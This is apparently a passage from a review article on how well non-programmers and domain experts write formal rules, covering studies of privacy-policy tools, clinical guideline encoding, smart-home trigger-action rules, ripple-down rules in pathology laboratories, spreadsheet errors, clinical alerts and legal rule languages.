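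The first 73 people are the ones relevant to this question, although some of them worked in IT. The survey and interviews suggested that committees of lawyers, business specialists, security staff and technologists usually write the policies. Brodie and colleagues concluded that privacy officers and managers needed to be able to write machine-readable rules without IT skills, and that none of the existing privacy technologies they examined allowed this.

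The 22 professionals who saw the prototype liked it, with average ratings of 5.4 out of 7 for the first version and 5.5 for the second. They also suggested running existing policies through the parser to look for gaps, a use the designers had not planned. If a rule did not specify why somebody may use the data, the form would show "none found" under purpose.

That check would catch a missing part of a rule but not a missing rule. To show missing rules, SPARCLE offered a table of user types against data types, where gaps appear as empty cells, much as in the tables for the A-7 aircraft. The professionals found the table clear, but Karat and colleagues did not know whether it would work for a real policy with hundreds of rules.

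None of this measured whether the professionals could write correct rules. They rated the tool, and the novices wrote the rules.

### What guidance changed in the laboratory

The 36 novices were employees of a large IT company, and Karat and colleagues don't report how many could program. They chose novices partly because few people are skilled at writing policies that software can enforce, and partly because people who write policies at work usually have no training in it either.

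Each participant wrote rules for three situations, one each from health care, government and banking. Each description contained five or six rules, including one condition, such as "If the customer agrees", and one obligation. Everyone first wrote in English without guidance, in any format they liked. Half then wrote in English with the guide and used the lists last, while the other half used the lists before the guide.

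The researchers gave one point for each correct element. A situation with five rules had 20 required elements plus one condition and one obligation, so the maximum score was 22 points.

| Method | Elements correct | Average time | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English without guidance | 42% | 15.2 minutes | 4.0 |
| English with a guide | 75% | 13.6 minutes | 4.7 |
| Choosing from lists | 80% | 16.5 minutes | 4.6 |

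Both kinds of guidance produced significantly better rules than free English. The difference between the guide and the lists could be due to chance, although people worked faster with the guide. For a situation worth 22 points, these averages correspond to about 9 correct elements without guidance and 17 or 18 with the lists.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, since the unguided task always came first. Karat and colleagues attribute most of it to the methods, because participants got no feedback on their first attempt. This is reasonable, but the comparison was also uneven because only the guide told people what a rule had to contain. Without it, they couldn't know that leaving out the purpose would lose them a point, and a colleague reading their rules might have understood the purpose anyway. So the 42% partly reflects people's ignorance of what the software needed, which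 a guide can easily fix.

The scoring also treats all elements as equally important. Someone who wrote the medical research rule above but forgot the patient's authorization would still earn five of the six points, or 83%. A computer that enforced that rule would let researchers read the records of patients who had never agreed. The scoring method, as described, doesn't subtract points for extra elements, so a rule that also gave the marketing department access could still get a perfect score. An error rate like the one calculated for the pharmacist's 100 requests would have exposed both problems.

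According to Brodie and colleagues, conditions were also the only category in which neither method did significantly better than free English. This might not be a failure of the guidance, since people may state a condition without prompting when the description contains one. Still, a rule often needs a condition to be safe, as the pharmacist's rule needs its "unless".

Without guidance, participants named the data more reliably than they named the person who could use it. Brodie and colleagues suggest that novices think about what information is accessible and forget to specify who can access it. A simple remedy is a form with a blank field for that person.

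The descriptions gave participants all the facts, so the test measured how well people put known rules into a required form. The surgeons who left out most of their decisions had a different problem, and a guide to the parts of a rule would have helped them only with rules they had already thought of.

### Templates from engineering

Engineers use similar guides for technical requirements. The best known is the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), which Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009. One of its patterns is "When [something happens], the [system] shall [do something]". The pharmacist could write, "When a nurse asks for a dose for a child whose weight isn't recorded, the assistant shall ask for the weight."

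Like a trigger-action rule, the template requires the writer to name an event and a response. But it has no slot for when the weight was measured, so a rule written with it would still accept the toddler's old measurement.

Mavin and colleagues tested their EARS templates by rewriting requirements from aircraft engine regulations, and found fewer problems such as vagueness in the new versions. They were engineers working on material from their own industry. This is decent evidence that the templates can improve a document, but it is weak evidence about what a pharmacist would do with them.

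### Doctors who encode clinical guidelines

The most direct evidence on domain experts comes from medicine. A clinical guideline recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition, and software can apply it only after someone has turned it into a formal structure. According to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, several groups designed languages for this, hoping that people who don't program could use them.

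Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel worked with Asbru, a formal language for clinical guidelines that is not a form of controlled English. A clinician marks up a guideline's text, sorting its contents into treatment plans and labelled slots for such things as a plan's aims and the conditions for starting or abandoning it.

The slots have precise meanings that are easy to confuse. Asbru distinguishes a filter condition, which decides whether a plan applies to a patient, from a setup condition, which somebody has to bring about before the plan can start. If the pharmacist's rule were part of a guideline, "the child has a recorded weight" could go in either slot. A filter condition would exclude unweighed children from the plan, while a setup condition would require staff to weigh them first. Both versions are valid Asbru, and an expert in children's doses can still choose the wrong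 one.

In *A quantitative assessment of a methodology for collaborative specification and evaluation* (2008), Shalom, Shahar and colleagues tested clinicians on three guidelines from different fields of medicine. Two clinical editors trained in the mark-up worked on each guideline independently. The researchers compared the editors' work with a reference version containing 196 plans and 326 other pieces of knowledge.

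The editors reproduced 97% of the plans and 91% of the other pieces. Correctness was less consistent, often differing widely between the two editors of the same guideline. The summary result is only that every editor did significantly better than random, which is a low bar for a medical system. The editors had more trouble with procedures, such as the order of treatments, than with definitions. Shalom and colleagues conclude that correct encoding mainly requires training in what the parts of the language mean.

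These clinicians scored higher than the IBM novices, but they also had much more help. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from training, medical knowledge or having a finished guideline to work from. Completeness here means that the editors carried over what was in the reference version. If the guideline had omitted premature babies, an editor could score 100% without mentioning them.

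The editors were also poor judges of their own understanding. *Ability of expert physicians to structure clinical guidelines* (2009) describes the same design and probably the same editors. Those who said they understood a feature of Asbru also tended to find it easy to use (a correlation of 0.87), but neither answer was significantly related to how correctly they used it. With two editors for each of three guidelines, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the result resembles the misplaced confidence of the participants who judged rules in capture the flag. Asking clinicians whether they are comfortable with a notation is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can use it.

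### How much the knowledge engineers did

Knowledge engineers helped before and after the editors marked up each guideline, although the title of an earlier account of this work, *Can physicians structure clinical guidelines?*, suggests that doctors did the job alone. Before the markup, expert physicians and knowledge engineers agreed on what each guideline meant in terms of Asbru, a step that the paper calls "indispensable". Afterwards, a physician and a knowledge engineer together produced the reference version for scoring the result.

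The first step, agreeing on an Asbru version, probably settled many of the hardest questions, because a group doing this will run into the guideline's vague phrases and unstated assumptions. If the pharmacist had first talked to an engineer who kept asking what "recorded" meant, the rule would have been better in any notation.

The editors' output was also only semi-formal, so a computer could not yet run it. Hatsek, Shahar and colleagues (2010) describe four stages in *A Scalable Architecture for Incremental Specification and Maintenance*: the original text, marked-up text, a semi-formal version and a version that a machine can execute. They write that clinicians "cannot and need not program in formal specification languages", and that knowledge engineers don't fully understand the medicine. They therefore have both groups work on the same guideline, using a graphical tool called Gesher.

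They tested the tool in three experiments with 27 clinicians and knowledge engineers in total. Both groups encoded guidelines with high completeness and correctness, but teams of one clinician and one knowledge engineer did best at defining medical concepts. This is a little surprising, because clinicians know medical terms well, and Shalom and colleagues had found definitions easier for them than procedures. But writing a formal definition means settling questions that doctors rarely have to ask each other, such as how long a measurement stays valid.

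Hatsek and colleagues also asked participants to rate the tool's usability. The ratings were high overall, but the clinicians rated it significantly lower than the knowledge engineers did.

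## Experiments on if-then rules written by end users

SPARCLE and Asbru give writers a form to fill in. Other researchers gave people no form at all and looked at what they wrote.

In 1981, Lance Miller, a psychologist at IBM, published a study in which he asked college students with no computer experience to write instructions for six filing problems in ordinary English. The students usually included a condition in the description of the things it applied to, writing something like "take the files of everyone over 50" instead of "if the person is over 50, take the file". They rarely wrote what to do when a condition was not met.

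Twenty years later, John Pane, Chotirat Ratanamahatana and Brad Myers at Carnegie Mellon University showed 14 children aged ten or eleven scenes from Pac-Man, a video game in which the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it. They used as little text as possible to avoid suggesting wording, and asked the children how they would tell a computer to do what the scenes showed. In 54% of their statements, the children named an event or condition and what should follow, such as moving to the next level when the dots are gone. Another 18% were constraints, such as not passing through walls, 16% were other descriptions, and 12% were direct commands.

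This suggested that if-then rules were a natural choice for non-programmers. But a video game consists largely of events, and Miller's students, who worked on filing problems with few events, wrote differently. The preference may depend on the task as much as on the people.

Pane and Myers also found, in work with both children and adults, that the words "and" and "not" cause trouble. People often say "and" where logic needs "or". If the pharmacist writes "no doses for patients who are babies and toddlers", a literal program will apply the rule to nobody, because no patient is both. It is just as unclear how much of a phrase "not" covers. "Not frail and elderly" could describe an elderly patient who isn't frail, or anyone who isn't both frail and elderly. Like Miller's students, the children tended to describe what normally happens and leave out the exceptions.

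### Events and states

Trigger-action rules became popular through services such as IFTTT ("If This Then That"), which lets people connect smart devices and online accounts. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which over 300 online workers produced 1,590 automations for a smart home. The simplest kind of rule, with one trigger and one action, was enough for 78% of the automations, while 17% needed several triggers. The pharmacist's rule also needs several, since it depends on a request, the patient's age and a missing weight.

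To combine triggers, people must distinguish events, which happen at a moment (such as "it starts raining"), from states, which last for a while (such as "it is raining"). Everyday English mostly lets them ignore this distinction.

Suppose someone wants a motorized window to stay closed in the rain. At 2 pm it starts raining while the window is open. At 3 pm, while it is still raining, somebody opens the window again. The table shows what three plausible rules would do.

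| Close the window if ... | 2 pm: rain starts, window is open | 3 pm: someone opens the window in the rain |
|---|---|---|
| it starts raining, while the window is open | Closes | Stays open |
| the window opens, while it is raining | Stays open | Closes |
| it starts raining and the window opens | Stays open | Stays open |

The owner needs both of the first two rules. Someone who reads "it starts raining" as "it is raining" will think the first is enough, and a test at 2 pm will seem to confirm it. The third rule seems the most thorough, but it works only if both events happen at the same instant.

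Rules that combine two states cause a different problem. "If it is raining and the window is open, send me a message" could produce one message or repeated messages for as long as both conditions hold. Zancanaro and colleagues repeat a well-known example, a rule that orders a pizza if its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop. A system that keeps rechecking the condition will keep ordering pizzas while the owner remains within that distance.

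A hospital rule can fail in the same way. "If a child's weight measurement becomes three months old, ask the nurse for a new one" would fire once, probably while the child was at home, and would not fire again when the child came back.

Huang and Cakmak (2015) drew attention to this distinction in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*. In two user studies, people interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they created rules for a given purpose. They also separated instantaneous actions, such as sending an email, from extended actions, which take time to finish, and sustained actions, which last until reversed, such as switching on a light. A person who writes "turn on the light at 6 pm" may forget to add a rule to turn it off.

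### What rule editors can catch

*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) collected nine classes of user error from earlier research and checked whether eight commercial platforms prevented them. No platform prevented them all. SmartRules and Stringify deliberately blocked rules that joined two events or two states. The other six avoided those errors only because they lacked the features needed to make them.

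Software can detect those combinations from the form of the rule, but a missing condition is much harder to detect. In an example from Palekar and colleagues, a rule turns off the porch light at 11 pm, and its owner comes home late to a dark porch. The owner forgot to add "and I am home", but another household might want the light off at 11 regardless. Palekar and colleagues suggest comparing a user's rules with those of many other users to spot likely omissions. This could work for porch lights, which thousands of people automate, but it is less promising for a rule that only one hospital needs.

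Experienced users also leave out conditions. Nandi and Ernst analyzed 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, a home automation platform for technically skilled people, and found that 80% had too few triggers.

Rules that each make sense alone can also interfere with each other. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, describe a loop in which posting a photo on Facebook saves it to a phone, saving it posts it on Instagram, and posting it there puts it back on Facebook. Their software, EUDebug, warns users about such conflicts and can simulate the rules step by step. Fifteen university students with no programming experience used it to enter 12 rules that together produced five problems. The students found the warnings useful for most of the problems, but needed the simulation to understand some of them. Because the researchers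 chose rules that would produce these problems, the study doesn't show how often people create conflicts on their own.

### Recognizing a faulty rule

In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can tell what a given rule will do. They grouped ten classes of bugs under control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 online participants a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, participants found it harder to predict a rule's behavior when the bug was present. This limits how well people can find errors by reading rules.

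Better wording might help people judge whether rules will work. Zancanaro and colleagues gave non-experts eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and asked whether the rules would achieve the goal. Participants judged rules that used "when" for events and "while" for states more accurately than rules that introduced every condition with "if". The researchers also told half of the participants that the system checks its rules repeatedly, and found some evidence that this helped them recognize rules that would not work.

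In a later study from the same group, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) asked 85 non-programmers which words they preferred for events and states, and tested which words helped them tell the two apart. Participants preferred "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" was about as unhelpful as "if" for telling them apart. The benefit in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from "while", or from seeing both words in one rule. The form of the verb also mattered, which makes sense because "starts raining" and "is raining" differ only in verb form.

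People's preference for a word is thus poor evidence that they understand it. Andrao and colleagues also discuss how this applies to interfaces based on language models. If a user tells a chatbot to "close the window when it's raining", the model still has to interpret "when it's raining" as an event or a state, and the user may not know that the phrase is ambiguous.

### Repairing a rule that is almost right

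Most of these experiments end when participants make a judgment, but *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (2022) also covers participants' attempts to fix the rules. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues recruited 30 participants online, some of whom had programming experience, and observed them for 84 hours in total. Each participant moved through a simulated 3-D home, experienced five automations that went wrong and tried to repair the rules. Ten participants had to edit the rules by hand, while the other 20 had software that suggested repairs.

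One task involved a bedroom blind whose owner wanted more sunlight. The owner had a rule that opened the blind whenever the brightness in the room fell below a certain level. When the owner switched off the lamp to sleep at night, the brightness fell and the blind opened. Adding one condition, such as "while it is bright outside", fixes the rule.

Only one of the ten participants without software found a completely correct repair. Some added a rule to close the blind at 10 pm and assumed it would stay closed. But the new rule closed the blind only once, at 10 pm, so the old rule opened it again when the lamp went off at 10:28.

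Across the five tasks, the paper's counts add up to nine or ten completely correct repairs in 50 attempts without software. About half of those came from the easiest task, in which a light turned on too late in winter and the participant only had to change a time. The success rate was very low even though the rules were already close to correct and the researchers had told participants what the problem was.

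In 21 of the 50 attempts, participants misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and all 21 failed. For example, some added "while the clock is 10 pm" to a rule, expecting it to run at 10 pm as well as at its usual times. The condition actually stopped the rule from running at almost any other time. (The distinction is easy to get backwards. In describing the tutorial, the paper itself pairs IF with states and WHILE with events, the reverse of its own definitions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because a later passage has it right.)

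Other failures had little to do with logic. In 14 attempts, participants chose devices that could not solve the problem. Four of the ten people working on the blind didn't know that the house had a brightness sensor outside. Others thought that a motion detector could detect a person who was sitting still. Similarly, a pharmacist might know children's doses well but not know that the hospital's database records when each child was weighed.

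Programming experience helped slightly overall, though the effect just missed statistical significance. But it also hindered some participants in a task about a garage door that sometimes stayed open. Seven people gave up because they wanted a loop that would check a sensor periodically, and the rule language had no loops. Six of the seven had programmed before. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something would have been enough.

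### From marked mistakes to a new rule

With one version of Zhang and colleagues' software, participants marked the mistakes and the computer generated possible repairs.

1. The user picks the blind and says that it should open less often. A timeline shows when it opened, and the user clicks on the times when it should have stayed closed.
2. The software prepares four kinds of change with blanks in them: add a condition to a rule, delete a condition, delete a rule, or add a new rule. In "while [sensor] is [value]", for instance, both the sensor and the value are still open.
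3. It replays the recorded history with these blanks and works out which choices would have prevented the blind from opening at each marked time. If the user had instead marked times when an action was missing, it would look for choices that cause the action between ten minutes before and five minutes after each mark.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, fills in the blanks. It keeps every change that fixes at least 30% of the marked mistakes.
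5. The software ranks the changes and shows them to the user, who picks one.

The ranking uses this score:

`score = missing actions added + unwanted actions prevented`
`        - other actions lost - 0.25 × other actions added`

As an invented example, suppose the rule opened the blind correctly three times during the day and wrongly at 10:28 pm on Monday and 11:05 pm on Tuesday. The user marks both mistakes. Deleting the rule prevents both mistakes but loses the three good openings, so it scores 2 - 3 = -1. Adding "while it is bright outside" prevents both mistakes and keeps the three good openings, so it scores 2.

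Adding "while the time is before 10 pm" also scores 2. But if the owner goes to bed at 12:30 am, which counts as before 10 pm, the blind will open. Both repairs fit the history equally well, because the owner went to bed before midnight on both nights. Zhang and colleagues counted a time limit like this as correct but imperfect for that reason. To choose between the repairs, someone has to think of the late night, and overlooking such a case is the kind of omission that examples were supposed to help with.

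The score also reflects the low stakes of a smart home. An extra action lowers the score by only a quarter of a point because pilot users often didn't mind extra automation, and sometimes preferred it. For an assistant that suggests medicine doses for children, an unrequested suggestion could be far worse than a missing one, so the weights would have to change.

### How much the software helped

Participants who marked mistakes made 35 completely correct repairs in 50 attempts, compared with nine or ten by people who edited by hand. They did significantly better on three of the five tasks. But they took about 11 minutes per task, more than twice as long, and needed help with the interface in almost every session.

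The other version of the software was designed to infer mistakes from what people did. If somebody closed the blind within a minute of its opening, the software treated the opening as unwanted. This was faster, at about six minutes per task, but it was significantly better than manual editing on only one task. It worked poorly when people noticed the problem late. In a task about a gate that stayed open overnight, the correct repair never appeared among the suggestions, because the residents were asleep and didn't close the gate. Mistakes in a hospital often take longer than a minute to notice, so inferring them from immediate corrections would be unreliable there too.

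Participants who marked mistakes reviewed repairs instead of writing them, but they still had to understand what they were reviewing. For the blind, the software produced the right repair, but only 50% to 60% of the participants using either version picked it. In 10 of the 100 sessions with software, people rejected every correct suggestion. One woman turned down the right condition for the blind because she thought it would make the rule run more often.

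The paper's text overstates how well the software helped people who misunderstood the logic. It reports that they succeeded in 14 of 23 sessions with the version in which people marked mistakes, and in 12 of 20 with the other version. Those figures are actually for sessions in which people misread words, and the appendix gives the correct ones as 4 of 13 and 1 of 8. Both rates are higher than the 0 of 21 without the software, but most people who misunderstood the logic failed with either version.

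Participants misread the rules, taking "outside" for "office" or "above" for "below", in around 20 of the 50 sessions with each version, but in at most three when they wrote the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people read rules less accurately when someone else wrote them. The software could show a picture of what each repair would have changed in the past, which should have exposed such mistakes, but participants used it in only 9 of 100 sessions.

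None of this showed up in the usability ratings. Participants gave manual editing 72 out of 100 and the two versions of the software 75 and 73, differences that could easily be due to chance.

### Saying what must never happen

People may do better if they can state the result they want and let a computer write the rules. The owner of the motorized window needed two rules to express one constraint, that the window must never be open while it is raining. AutoTap, a system that several members of Zhang's team published in 2019, lets users enter such constraints, translates them into temporal logic, and generates rules that satisfy them. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes when they stated constraints than when they wrote trigger-action rules.

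This is one of the more hopeful results for domain experts, because their knowledge is often about what must not happen. But success depends heavily on what people are trying to say. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 447 online participants to write policies of this kind, find problems in rules and correct them. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy in some scenarios, and nobody did in others. An average across them would reflect the researchers' choice of scenarios more than the participants' ability.

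McCall and colleagues also found that people did not always object to the patterns that security tools flag as undesirable. A tool that reports every such pattern as an error would be checking the rules against what its designers want instead of what the user wants.

### Ordinary homes and expert work

Home automation takes little expertise, since everyone knows that a bedroom blind shouldn't open at midnight. These experiments therefore mostly isolate difficulties with logic, along with some ignorance of the devices. Knowing more about medicine would not teach a pharmacist the difference between an event and a state, so there is little reason to expect domain experts to avoid these mistakes. They might be more careful, because a wrong dose does more harm than a porch light that stays off, but care would not help someone who is confident in the wrong reading of a rule.

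As in capture the flag, Zhang and colleagues' participants knew from the start what counted as a failure, so the experiment did not test whether an expert would notice a wrong dose.

Studying teachers would better test whether domain experts can write usable rules. Andrao's *End-User Programming for Smart Educational Devices* proposes studying how teachers could use trigger-action rules to adapt smart devices to individual students. A teacher would have to decide, for example, how many wrong answers a particular child can give before needing a hint, and when a hint would only stop the child from thinking.

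## Rule systems that domain experts have maintained at work

A teacher who wrote such a rule would soon see whether it worked, because some of the children would be stuck or bored if it didn't, and could change it the next day. Most of the experiments so far did not let participants revise their rules after seeing them in use. Experts who have maintained rules at work for years have been able to do so, and the longest record of such work comes from pathology laboratories.

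A chemical pathologist is a doctor who interprets blood tests and similar measurements and writes comments for the doctor who ordered them. In the 1980s the Garvan Institute, a medical research centre in Sydney, ran an expert system that commented on thyroid tests, but its rules became hard to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that the people working on the system noticed that pathologists justified their conclusions with reasons that suited the case in front of them, rather than explaining how they had reached those conclusions.

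Paul Compton and his colleagues turned this observation into a method called ripple-down rules. The expert waits until the software gets a real case wrong, then points out what is different about that case. The expert therefore doesn't have to state general knowledge in advance, which is the step that caused the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

### One correction at a time

In an invented example, the pharmacist maintains the prescribing assistant this way. At first the only rule is a default, rule 0, under which the assistant suggests a dose for any patient.

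1. A nurse asks for a new dose for Ana, who is five and has no weight on record. The assistant is about to suggest one. The pharmacist disagrees, picks the features "child" and "no weight on record", and enters the right response, "ask for the weight". This becomes rule 1, and the software stores Ana's case with it.
2. A nurse wants to repeat an existing prescription for Ben, who is seven and has no weight on record either. Under rule 1 the assistant asks for the weight, but the pharmacist would simply repeat the prescription. The software lists the differences between Ben's case and Ana's, which are the age and the type of request. The pharmacist picks the type of request, and this becomes rule 2, an exception to rule 1. Ana's case lacks that feature, so her verdict stays the same.
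3. A nurse asks for a new dose for Carla, who is two and whose recorded weight is eight months old. Rule 1 does not apply, so the default would give her a dose. The pharmacist picks "weight more than three months old" and enters "ask for a new weight". The software places rule 3 where it can affect only patients whom rule 1 does not catch, so it cannot change the verdicts for Ana and Ben.

The result looks like this, with the stored case in brackets:

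`Rule 0: suggest a dose`
`- except rule 1: child, no weight on record -> ask for the weight (Ana)`
`-- except rule 2: repeat prescription -> repeat it (Ben)`
`- if rule 1 does not apply, rule 3: weight over 3 months old -> ask for a new weight (Carla)`

The software works down through the rules from the top, and the last rule that applies determines the verdict. In the original form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule. The pharmacist therefore has to understand only the wrong verdict and the stored case behind it, not the whole collection of rules.

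Rule 3 shows a limit to the protection of earlier verdicts. The pharmacist was thinking of a toddler and forgot to pick "child", so the assistant will now also ask for a new weight for a fifty-year-old last weighed a year ago. Last week the default handled such patients correctly. Because it was right, nobody wrote a rule for them and the software stored no case, so the pharmacist gets no warning. Richards gives a similar example of an expert who defines a leopard by its black spots and then meets a spotted toad.

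The software also does not check whether the reason makes medical sense. The pharmacist could have picked "seven years old" for Ben, and the software would have accepted it, even though this real difference from Ana is medically irrelevant.

The next fifty-year-old will expose the mistake in rule 3, and the pharmacist can then add an exception. The expert doesn't have to think of every case in advance, but somebody does have to look at the verdicts. In the version that Pacific Knowledge Systems sells to laboratories, an expert has to approve every first-of-a-kind report before it goes out, according to the product's manual, *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2019). Carla has already had the same response, so whether the fifty-year-old's report would count as the first of a kind depends on how the software sorts reports.

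The expert also depends on work that others do first. Richards writes that a knowledge engineer will probably train the expert and help decide which features the expert can choose from. If nobody has set up the software to calculate the age of a weight measurement, the pharmacist cannot select that age as a feature.

### Thousands of rules, a minute or two each

The first ripple-down system in daily use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book that Compton co-wrote, gives its history. A doctor training in chemical pathology built about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went live. PEIRS commented on about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day. Building the rules needed no programming skills and fitted into ordinary duties.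 When a report needed several comments, the doctor had to add much the same rule several times, a problem that later versions of the method fixed. PEIRS ended because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases.

Some of the people behind PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems. By the same account, its customers have built more than 800 sets of rules, the largest of which has about 16,000 rules. The pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training, though the company's staff may start them off with a small set.

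Another system reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most 98 hours, or about two minutes per rule, which agrees with the company's reported median of one to two minutes. The figure is so low partly because it excludes the time pathologists spend reading a report and working out why they disagree with it before they open the rule editor.

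*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), a study of the company's logs, found that experts kept adding rules for years, and that adding a rule took no longer in a large or old collection than in a small or new one. This is impressive because older expert systems had problems when their rule collections grew large.

### How often the pathologists' rules are wrong

The best figures on the quality of the rules come from *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013), a paper that the company publishes. It covers 185 sets of rules in 12 laboratories, which together produced about 7.5 million reports over six months in 2011.

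Laboratories can let a type of report go out unchecked once staff have seen it often enough without needing to change it. They sent out 85.4% of the reports this way. Staff read the other 1.1 million and changed roughly 107,000 (9.7%) of them. Only 3.5% of those changes led to a new rule, or 0.3% of the reports staff read.

Compton considers the 0.3% the better measure of real errors, because many changes had nothing to do with a wrong rule. Some comments were notes to the laboratory staff, who deleted them as intended, and some trainees liked to reword the text. But counting new rules can understate the errors, because one bad rule could spoil 200 reports before a pathologist repairs it with a single new rule. The true error rate among the reports that staff read is therefore probably between 0.3% and 9.7%, assuming that the staff noticed the errors.

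The paper also concludes that the software gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases. Compton counts every report that staff did not change as appropriate, including the 6.4 million that nobody read. The unread reports may well be better than average, since laboratories release unread only the types that staff have rarely had to change. A fairer figure comes from the sets of rules for which staff read every report, where they changed 10.6%. These sets were specialized and had few cases, so they may have been harder to get right. One such laboratory writes long letters about bone density. Its staff changed just 2.5% of reports but wrote rules for more than half of those changes.

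One laboratory came to trust its rules gradually. Staff at first changed about 7% of the reports, and almost none after the pathologist added seven rules. The laboratory let 14% of reports go out unchecked after about 2,000 cases and 40% after 4,000. Staff then changed a larger share of the reports they checked, because the easy ones no longer reached them. After 43 more rules and 8,000 cases in total, 80% went out unchecked. Later, staff stopped making changes, although no rules had been added. Compton suggests they had decided their small changes were not worth making. They may also have been reading less closely.

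Even on the least favorable interpretation, staff did not need to change most of the reports they read. Doctors wrote these rules, and none of the experiments on writing rules had results nearly as good.

### Spreadsheets

Spreadsheet formulas are probably the largest body of rules that people without programming training write at work. They calculate bonuses, budgets and nurses' shifts, and many stay in use for years. A formula has an intended result for each input, so it can be correct or incorrect in the same way as a rule, although it is not quite a behavioral specification.

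Raymond Panko, an American business professor, has collected studies of spreadsheet errors since the 1990s. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 people who worked alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. Audits of spreadsheets from real organizations have usually found lower rates. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives Panko's range for these audits as 0.38% to 2.5% of cells, and explains how such small rates add up. If a proportion p of formulas is wrong and a spreadsheet has n different formulas, the chance of at least one error is

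`1 - (1 - p)^n`

If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, a workbook with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error, and a workbook with 300 has a 95% chance. This is consistent with the four most recent audits of whole workbooks listed in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), in which auditors found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets.

The statistic that around 90% of spreadsheets contain errors is less alarming than it sounds. *Correctness is not enough* notes that auditors differ in how they define a significant error and may have picked spreadsheets that already looked suspicious. The formula also assumes that errors fall at random, but they cluster.

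Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 50 working spreadsheets without access to the people who wrote them and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how they defined an error. For a later study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), they recruited 25 volunteers from five organizations, including two consulting firms and a college. Each volunteer supplied a spreadsheet, two researchers audited it independently, and the volunteer then reviewed the suspected errors with the researchers.

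The researchers raised 381 issues, but only 117 were errors. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, while two spreadsheets from a single organization accounted for 66. Of the 117 errors, 47 did not affect any result, often because a formula referred to the wrong cell but that cell contained the same number as the correct one. Such an error may affect results once somebody changes an input. Most of the other errors changed a result by less than 10%, but one amounted to more than $100 million.

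The auditors looked for formulas that did not do what the author wanted. They could not detect cases where the author had misunderstood the problem or left something out, which Powell and colleagues think may be the most serious errors. Because the authors made the final decision on what counted as an error, they may also have persuaded the auditors to dismiss some real ones.

Authors' confidence in their work is a poor guide to its quality, at least in the laboratory. In an experiment published in 1987, Polly Brown and John Gould of IBM had nine experienced spreadsheet users build three spreadsheets each. They were quite confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors. In the field, the problem seems to be more that people tolerate errors. Many of the volunteers in the field were not especially surprised by their errors. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right"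 and kept it because it gave the right answer, and others no longer used the result. They mostly blamed time pressure.

Powell and colleagues saw no sign that people take more care with spreadsheets when more is at stake. One of the best spreadsheets in the sample scheduled doctors and nurses, where a mistake would have been easy to notice and fix. Some of the worst calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran into billions.

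### Clinical alerts that stop working

Hospitals use rules in their electronic records to warn doctors, for example when a patient on a certain drug is due for a blood test. Clinicians usually decide what an alert should do, and analysts with technical training build it. So these rules are weak evidence of what clinicians can write alone, but they show what can happen to a correct rule over time.

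In 2016, Adam Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions in clinical alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It stopped working when somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system, because the rule still looked for the old code. An alert about testing children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited its rule. The other two malfunctions produced unwanted alerts, including advice to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one.

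The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such systems at their hospitals. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two thirds saw one at least once a year. The survey did not measure what share of rules malfunctioned.

A wrong alert annoys doctors, who may complain, but when an alert fails to appear, they can easily assume the patient doesn't need one. The amiodarone alert stopped appearing for years before anyone noticed. The pharmacist's rule could also fail unnoticed if a new hospital database stored missing weights as zero.

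### Tax rules and the analysts who write them

Tax and benefit offices apply many written rules, and some have tried to involve legal experts more directly in turning those rules into code. The Dutch tax authority has spent over a decade developing RegelSpraak ("rule speech"), a controlled form of Dutch. Its sentences resemble careful legal prose, and software turns them into programs that calculate people's taxes.

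The tax authority's staff and their academic partners described RegelSpraak in 2021 as a language that tax experts without technical training can read, which is a more modest aim than having them write it. Rule analysts, who specialize in turning legislation into precise rules, do most of the writing and work with tax lawyers and developers. The language has proved good enough for daily use in a national tax system, but nobody seems to have published how many errors people make when writing in it, or how many the lawyers catch.

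The French project Catala, a programming language for legislation, explicitly divides the work between a lawyer and a programmer, who are meant to go through the law side by side. When its developers used it for French family benefits, they found an error in the official software.

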